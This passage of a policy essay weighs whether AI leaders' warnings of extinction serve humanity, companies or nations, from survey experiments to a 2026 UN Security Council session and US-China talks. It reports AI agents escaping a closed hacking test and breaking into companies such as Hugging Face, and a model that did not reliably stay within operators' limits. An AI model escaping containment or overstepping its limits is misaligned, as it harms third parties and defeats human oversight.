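Distraction is the only one of the three accusations that anyone has tested with experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online surveys from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

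The researchers assigned participants to read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in a control group, none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be.

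The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
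|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and someone who tests that many will find a few striking results by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

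Most of the changes are in the opposite direction to what the critics would predict. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. This fall did not appear again in the third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

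This is good evidence against the claim that readers can worry about only so much. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so long-term risks could still draw their attention away from present ones.

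Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the catastrophic narrative already shapes policy decisions and closes off alternatives. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from very large models.

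Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered the power of the big technology companies or the infrastructure on which AI depends. The second finding fits the hidden-inequality version of the charge, since this literature discusses a danger to humanity but rarely mentions the firms creating it. However, they included only papers listed in two academic databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.

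The political examples that Bareis and colleagues give show that the warnings reached people in power, but not that they displaced other concerns. The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers finished a few months after von der Leyen's speech, deals at length with biased hiring software and police use of face recognition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed several bills that month on deepfakes and other present harms. Bareis and colleagues also say that the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. That seems wrong for at least two of the three, since Andreessen has ridiculed people who fear extinction from AI, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

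*Big bang, low bar* points out a more basic problem with *Nature*'s complaint. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Calling extinction speculative doesn't give a reason to disregard it, because even a small chance of it could deserve some attention. How much depends on how small the chance is, and experts disagree widely about that.

### What the companies asked for and what they supported

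Two weeks before the statement appeared, Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A company would say this if it wanted to keep out competitors or if it thought the models were dangerous. How companies respond to actual bills is better evidence of their motives.

OpenAI's record does not fit the simple accusation of regulatory capture, that it wanted heavy rules to crush its rivals. In May 2023 Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. *Time* then reported that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, saying that safety rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws. That May Altman told senators that it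 would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company releases a model, though he had proposed something similar two years before. A firm trying to crush its rivals through regulation would have welcomed at least one of these measures. OpenAI seems instead to have supported regulation in general while opposing most specific proposals.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Sacks attacked this record a month later.

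One answer to his complaint about start-ups is that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply most of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties therefore fall on Anthropic itself and its largest competitors. But start-ups dispute that the threshold protects them, as Lawfare reports, and legislators could later lower it.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives Sacks's suspicion more support. In the summer of 2026, other companies signed a letter in favour of such models, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026) describes its separate response, in which Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and called for a crackdown on "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He cited cyberattacks, biological weapons and authoritarian governments. These may all be good reasons, but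 a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from competitors that sell something similar for much less.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, in the same month that California added to its own AI laws. A national law might restrain the industry more than any law now in force, or it might replace stricter state laws with a weaker standard. Given OpenAI's earlier requests, its call will be more useful as evidence once a specific bill has been introduced. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. The two companies issue similar warnings while Anthropic and OpenAI's president fund opposing campaigns, so "the industry's interest" is too general to explain either company's position.

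### People who gave something up

The charge that warnings of extinction from AI disguise the speakers' own interests would be weaker if people with other interests gave the same warning, or if the speakers lost something by giving it.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. Bengio works at a university and sells no AI model. Academics have interests too, since alarm can bring them grants and fame. Much of the Center for AI Safety's early money came from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. But these interests differ from those of a company that needs customers.

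In October 2025 a different group called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not. They agreed with the description of the danger when it came without a remedy that would have stopped their work. One could defend them by arguing that a prohibition is a bad remedy, but the contrast fits the suspicion that their concern for humanity does not extend to accepting limits on their business.

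Some employees have taken risks to stay free to criticise their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking about the risks of AI (*OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, South China Morning Post). A company would have no reason to silence people who warn of extinction if their warnings were advertising.

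Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he said. NDTV reports that he left before his shares vested.

Coxon's account clears his former colleagues at Anthropic of lying. His accusation is that they understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is very close to what Carr found among the League's supporters. A company that sincerely believes both that humanity is safest when the most careful developer leads and that it is that developer will conclude that its own success is good for everyone. It can reach that conclusion without cynicism, and an outsider cannot refute it by showing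 that the company wants to make money.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and broken into at least two companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

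OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it paused training again after another escape, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of a successor that did not reliably stay within its operators' limits.

A company that treated safety purely as a slogan would probably have avoided these decisions, because they had a cost. They are weaker evidence of concern about extinction. Any firm whose product breaks into other people's computers has reasons to stop and repair it, including lawsuits, angry customers and investigators. A pause in training also leaves existing products on sale. Reuters reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and the press expected the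 company to sell shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion. OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its own valuation, Arab News reports. The cost of a two-week delay is small beside these sums. Warnings can even help a company sell shares, because American law lets investors sue if it fails to disclose serious risks.

### Asking everyone to slow down together

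In June Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies work out a way to pause development together if the risks grew (*Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

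The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day and soon passed 1,200. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories' employers, along with much smaller laboratories. The Decoder describes the signatories as disagreeing among themselves, which is some evidence that nobody wrote the list for them.

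But Axios reports that Amodei signed the letter, that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, so signing it was not an act of rebellion. Most employees risked little by signing, though perhaps not all of them felt that way. The copy of the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total.

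Critics quickly called the letter regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. A company might prefer not to stop alone. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival. It would lose its lead by pausing alone for six months, but if both companies paused, it would keep the lead and go on selling the better product. The leading company would therefore ask for a joint pause whether it feared for humanity or for its market share.

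The positions AI leaders have taken on slowing development fit their commercial interests uncomfortably well. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The pause would have given other companies time to catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign the letter, but Elon Musk did, in the same month he founded his own AI company. In 2026, with competitors close behind, OpenAI supported a slowdown that would bind them too. Its agents had just attacked two companies, which may also explain why it changed its mind, and the timing fits both explanations.

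Antitrust law exists partly because of this suspicion. When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, so courts scrutinize any such agreement. Felstead (2026) warns that the law might prevent the pause Anthropic had in mind, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that fear of regulators already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of whose interests it serves than the request for one. "Pacing the frontier" could mean a pause on new releases alone, which would let the leaders continue their research in private, or a limit on the most advanced training, checked by outsiders, which would restrain the leaders first and let others narrow the gap.

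Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, a coordinated pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. This is the most useful of the promises, because outsiders who work inside a company can later contradict it in public. The promise's value depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they may publish.

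OpenAI made a more demanding promise years ago. Its charter says that if a careful, value-aligned project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Doing so would be strong evidence of the company's sincerity.

Some people outside the industry also want the companies to coordinate. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to work together on a slower pace in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September. The lawmakers wrote that such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They have no AI company to protect, though Sacks blamed their laws, among others, on Anthropic.

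### Four speakers at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei took their warning to a UN Security Council meeting convened by France. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Altman said that people could lose control of the future to AI. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by common standards for testing models.

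Nobody elected either of them. The Council's rules allow it to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and the chair usually reads out these invitations at the start of a meeting. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records an example from a year earlier. Guests invited this way are witnesses and have no authority to represent anybody. The heads of companies answer to their boards and investors. Bengio, who spoke first, had the best claim to an international mandate because he co-chaired a scientific panel created by the 193 members of the General Assembly, but the panel's job is to assess evidence. All four speakers came from the United States, Canada or France.

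The people who build AI don't need permission to warn of its dangers, and they know things about it that diplomats do not. But they would need some authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and at present they make that decision every time they train a larger model. Altman conceded the point. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the executives' warnings and said that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster.

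The other two speakers objected to parts of the companies' account. Bengio told the Council not to accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race" and said the companies' own choices had created it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly agreed. Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reports him saying that companies had slowed down alone before and would do so again. That is hard to reconcile with the letter his company had endorsed two months earlier, which said that competition keeps companies from slowing down alone.

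Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, said that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else, and between a few countries and the rest. He also rejected "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His remedy was open-source models, which are his company's business. Everyone at the table had interests at stake, but those interests conflicted, which made the session more informative than a briefing by only the two largest companies would have been.

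The United States refused any new global structure to restrain AI, and the speakers had no way to change its position. Even the diplomats who wanted the meeting appealed to the interests of states as well as those of humanity. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, one European diplomat told reporters beforehand that the meeting was meant to show how a loss of control could affect international security and "the security of individual states", and that these questions fell squarely within the Council's mandate.

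## AI recast as a matter of national security

The people who signed the 2023 warning presented AI as a danger to everyone, whoever built it. By 2024, some people close to the technology were describing a different danger, that the wrong country would build it first. This was Sears's national framing again. People who accepted it wanted their own country to speed up rather than every country to slow down.

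### A lead for the free world

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) made an influential case for developing AI faster. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI, he argued, could then compress ten years of AI progress into one year and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

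In a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could decide any war. He compared it with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. The leading state might also find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons. China could still catch up, because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal what it needs from badly guarded American laboratories. A dictator with superintelligence might then rule forever, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

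Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. Keeping such machines under control might require a delay of, say, six months at the most dangerous moment. A country two years ahead could stop that long and still lead by a year and a half, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not stop. He therefore wanted the United States to build a long lead, use part of it for safety work and use the rest to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because any country could break out of it and race to a decisive advantage.

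He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. But he was also concerned about everyone else. He opened the chapter with a passage by Churchill on the human race and war, and the endless tyranny he feared counts as an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. In his view, an American victory protects humanity, a position closer to what Carr called the harmony of interests than to plain nationalism.

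His historical evidence is weak, however. He cited the control of nuclear weapons as proof that his method works, because American power backed a bargain that gave other countries peaceful nuclear technology. But when governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union also had a large arsenal, and the two rivals had submitted identical drafts the year before. In 1946, when the United States did have a decisive lead, its proposal failed.

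Seeking a long lead in AI cannot be good advice for every country. A Chinese official who accepted every step of the argument would conclude that China must win. If he also believed that an American lead would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, he would have a reason to attack before that happened.

### Counting words

In his essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory of the two framings and pointed out this risk of an early attack. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. As evidence, he counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's writing. Of seven uses of "existential", he found one that clearly meant a risk to humanity from AI and three that referred to an "existential race" with China.

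Those totals cover the whole essay, but its central chapter leaves a different impression. From the opening of *The Free World Must Prevail* to its warning about a neck-and-neck race, "national security" occurs once, "humanity" twice and "self-destruction" three times. "Existential" also occurs once there, describing the risk that AI will produce new means of mass death, and this is presumably the use that Futerman counted as being about humanity. In the essay's introduction and list of contents, "national security" occurs twice, both times to mean the state's security apparatus rather than what it protects.

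Word counts can show what kind of reader an author has in mind, but they miss synonyms such as "mankind" and don't measure which aims he would sacrifice for others. His choices when protecting humanity conflicts with American advantage reveal more. Aschenbrenner would spend six months of a long lead on safety, so he would give up some American advantage to reduce the danger to humanity. But he expects a country with only a two-month lead to keep racing, and his remedy is a bigger lead. Futerman's best evidence is therefore a sentence he quotes: "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

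Futerman also noticed that officials would find it hard to slow down once they were ahead, because building the lead would have required them to believe that the nation's survival depended on racing. The American bomb project continued after Germany's had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" that turned out to be in their own favour.

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard superintelligence is to control. Aschenbrenner thought the problem could be solved, possibly within months. A two-year lead is valuable if six more months of work would be enough, but if the problem needs twenty years, no lead would be long enough and only an agreement to stop could help. Neither man could show how long it would take. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, which is a reason to check his dates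 but doesn't settle how long the work would take.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, whose centre had published the 2023 statement on extinction, took up the national framing in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defence contract. They opposed the kind of crash programme Aschenbrenner expected, arguing that China would respond if the United States tried to dominate it.

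They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work like this:

1. A state begins a project that might give it superintelligence well before anyone else.
2. Its rivals find out, through spies or by watching its data centres.
3. They fear the project whether it works or not. If it works, its owner may dominate them, and if its owner loses control, the machine may kill them too.
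4. They sabotage it, at first by secretly interfering with the computers and in the last resort by bombing the data centres.
5. A state that expects this does not begin the project.

The strategy had two other parts. States would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which the three writers considered a common interest, and they would compete by making their own chips and drones to avoid depending on Taiwan.

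Sabotage would directly protect the states able to carry it out. Kenya could not disable an American data centre, though Kenyans would benefit if the threat of sabotage prevented a disaster. Everyone else's safety is a by-product, and it depends on the great powers fearing the right projects. A state might attack a careful project that threatened its power and ignore a reckless one that seemed too weak to matter. If two rivals advanced at the same dangerous speed, neither would be about to dominate the other. Each could still fear that the other would lose control, but would struggle to demand a halt while running the same risk.

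The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear threat succeeds if nobody carries it out, and everyone can tell whether a city has been bombed. With AI, governments would have to judge an unfinished program, probably from stolen information, and decide whether it justified attacking another nuclear power. The three writers knew this could escalate, and suggested that countries build data centres far from cities.

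### A forecast that may bring itself about

A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht objected to the assumption, shared by the strategy and Aschenbrenner's essay, that security agencies are bound to take over advanced AI. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the security apparatus. In the Copenhagen School's sense, a successful warning of extinction would also count as securitisation, even if the military were not involved.

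Leicht found little sign of such a takeover in early 2025. Pentagon contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. Private investors were already funding AI progress, and the politicians closest to the industry wanted the government to leave it alone.

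People kept predicting a takeover anyway, and Leicht thought many of them had an interest in doing so. A few big companies could use government contracts to keep out new competitors. Safety advocates needed an argument that would appeal to Republicans, who disliked regulating a commercial product. Others then adapted their proposals to the policy they expected, which made that policy more likely. He feared the result would be hard to reverse. Officials could answer outside experts by saying the real information was secret, and a commercial race could become a military one.

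The record since then is mixed. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of the most advanced models before their release. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes that order to worries about the models' ability to attack computer systems. Those worries would have existed without Aschenbrenner's essay. The public evidence does not show whether the essay influenced these events or only anticipated them. The companies still build and own the models, but Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

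### How safe is safe enough

Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the technology industry, raise a different objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk has let AI developers decide how much danger the public should accept.

They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers could work out how often a reactor might kill someone, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide whether that was too often. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He proposed this during the Cold War, so rivalry with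 the Soviet Union did not prevent people from setting such a limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers speak of safety cases and "red-teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its faults) without an agreed limit or a clearly defined use. Calling unreliable models safe then helps get them into military systems, even though they would have failed the older tests. The two researchers call this "safety revisionism" and believe it will weaken American defences, because an adversary can exploit the models' faults.

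Their criticism is therefore made partly on behalf of national security. It gives good support to the version of the charge in which protecting humanity borrows the habits of national security, though here the habits are worse than those the armed forces already had. Their criticism is less convincing when they treat people who fear extinction and people who want an arms race as one group. Futerman fears extinction and opposes the race, as do many who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

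Starr's limit would suit such people very well. A technology with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year would carry ten times the risk the limit allows, even without counting future generations.

### From safety to security

Official language moved in the same direction as the essays, though less evenly. In November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, wanted AI to be safe "for the good of all" and agreed that many of the risks were international and needed cooperation. The declaration did not mention extinction or require any specific action, but it did not present any country as the enemy.

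Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time, and the United States soon followed with one of the same name. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave aside bias and free speech. He said the change would protect "our citizens – and those of our allies". Leicht soon joked about people who hurried to rename the safety institute to fit the new mood.

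That June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned his institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Critics of existential-risk work usually say that appeals to humanity disguise the state's interests, whereas Lutnick said that national security was itself the disguise, much as Wolfers had warned in 1952. But he was less opposed to the phrase than he sounded, since he also told the new centre to examine foreign AI systems for security risks and to protect American companies from foreign regulation.

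An institute can change its name without changing its work. The British institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, which is as much a danger to humanity as to Britain. The names are better evidence of what ministers thought would win support, and by 2025 ministers no longer expected "safety" to do so.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House returned to AI safety after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

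Each company promised four layers of protection. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not name a common auditor or a testing method.

The signatories used broad language about who would benefit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their hope for a good future for "the American people and the world" and their aim of "a safe future for everyone". A person in Lagos could read this as a promise to her too, but she has no way to enforce it. Americans have hardly any way to enforce it either, although the signatories said it might one day make sense to turn the steps into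 law.

The government's other announcements had a more national focus. On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. They had 60 days to propose a definition, so federal offices were to use the term before it was defined. On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it must describe the risks and opportunities within 120 days.

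A country can be secure without leading the world. Aschenbrenner at least gave reasons why coming second in the AI race would be fatal. Trump's order treats the lead itself as the aim, so it leaves out the step where someone might ask how much of that lead is worth giving up for safety.

### One dialogue with two names

The Chinese and US governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting led to no regular talks. They tried again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which listed the talks after tariffs and investment as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Trade officials were therefore handling any danger AI posed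 to humanity.

Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries would also set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed on the new term. Beijing's statement, however, called the talks the China-US AI dialogue. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China approved of the dialogue itself.

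The choice of term may only be a courtesy towards Trump's favourite phrase, but the two names suggest different agendas. "Super intelligence" suggests a few extremely powerful systems, where the United States leads, while "AI" includes ordinary products and the chips that Washington won't sell to China. An official term can also spread quickly. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, published by the American government's broadcaster VOA, calls Hugging Face an "SI platform", although the company mostly hosts models that nobody would describe as superintelligent.

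Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to be narrow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country might trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested warnings for accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allowed. He considered China behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

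In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a speech setting out the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) summarises them as protecting both states from the risks and preventing misunderstandings. Bessent also hoped to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That last aim would serve everyone, but otherwise he was promising security to two states. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to hold their third meeting of the year.

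### Humanity and sovereignty in Chinese

Chinese officials mention humanity more readily when they talk about AI than Vuori found they did about nuclear war. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called for AI that benefits humankind and always remains under human control. China also asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

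In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies.

This language suits China, which wants to buy the advanced chips that American export controls deny it. An equal right to AI would remove the controls, and respect for sovereignty would keep foreign inspectors out of Chinese laboratories. This gives some support to the charge that appeals to "humanity" disguise the speaker's own interest. But the Chinese position also attracts many poorer countries, which want better access to AI and have no laboratories to hide. They might notice that China offers them a right to develop the technology but says much less about how they could stop China or the United States from taking risks with it.

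The Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about controlling AI. It censors newspapers and is unlikely to welcome machines that ignore instructions. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was recommending safety measures as a way to develop AI faster, a position Aschenbrenner might also accept.

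### What the national framing gets right

Whatever its dangers, the national framing appeals to governments, which have the power to act. They control the sale of advanced chips, can enter a data centre with a warrant and have agencies that look for spies. No body that speaks for humanity can do any of this. A campaign that wants AI companies inspected next year will need a ministry to do it, and ministries spend money on what their own country needs.

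National governments, at least in democracies, are also accountable to voters, who can remove a minister for taking foolish risks. Nobody elected the people who speak for humanity. But foreigners can't vote the minister out, so this argument works best for dangers that don't cross borders.

Rivals may also refuse to restrain themselves. Aschenbrenner's fear that one side would break out of a treaty resembles Haley's question about North Korea and the nuclear ban. People who want a joint slowdown need an answer, probably one that involves counting chips and monitoring the power use of large data centres. Until they have one that works, it is not irrational for a government to keep some lead. Some national measures also help everyone. If an American laboratory guards its models well, terrorists can't steal them either. Futerman accepts such protection as long as it remains part of ordinary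 politics.

A state can also have purely selfish reasons to avoid losing control of AI. An AI that escapes its makers' control will probably damage their country early on, and VOA says both governments risk a crisis that neither intended. But self-interest has limits, as the earlier example of a state that counts only its own citizens showed. It is enough to make a government want an off switch, but perhaps not to make it give up a large military advantage to reduce everyone's risk slightly.

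### How the two framings could work together

States have sometimes protected humanity by looking after themselves. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each mainly feared being attacked by mistake, but the agreement also made the rest of the world safer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The members of the nuclear ban treaty, who had no nuclear weapons of their own to protect, made a similar demand in December 2026.

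These promises require little sacrifice, since military leaders already want to keep the decision to start a war in human hands. A government would provide better evidence that the two framings can be combined if it reported an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories that its rival would not otherwise have discovered. The evidence would be stronger still if the leading country limited its most advanced training, let outsiders check the limit and kept to it after its rival had narrowed the gap. Aschenbrenner makes a weaker version of the same prediction in his plan, that a country with a comfortable lead will give up some of it for safety. If the United States kept its lead and never did so, that would be evidence against his view.

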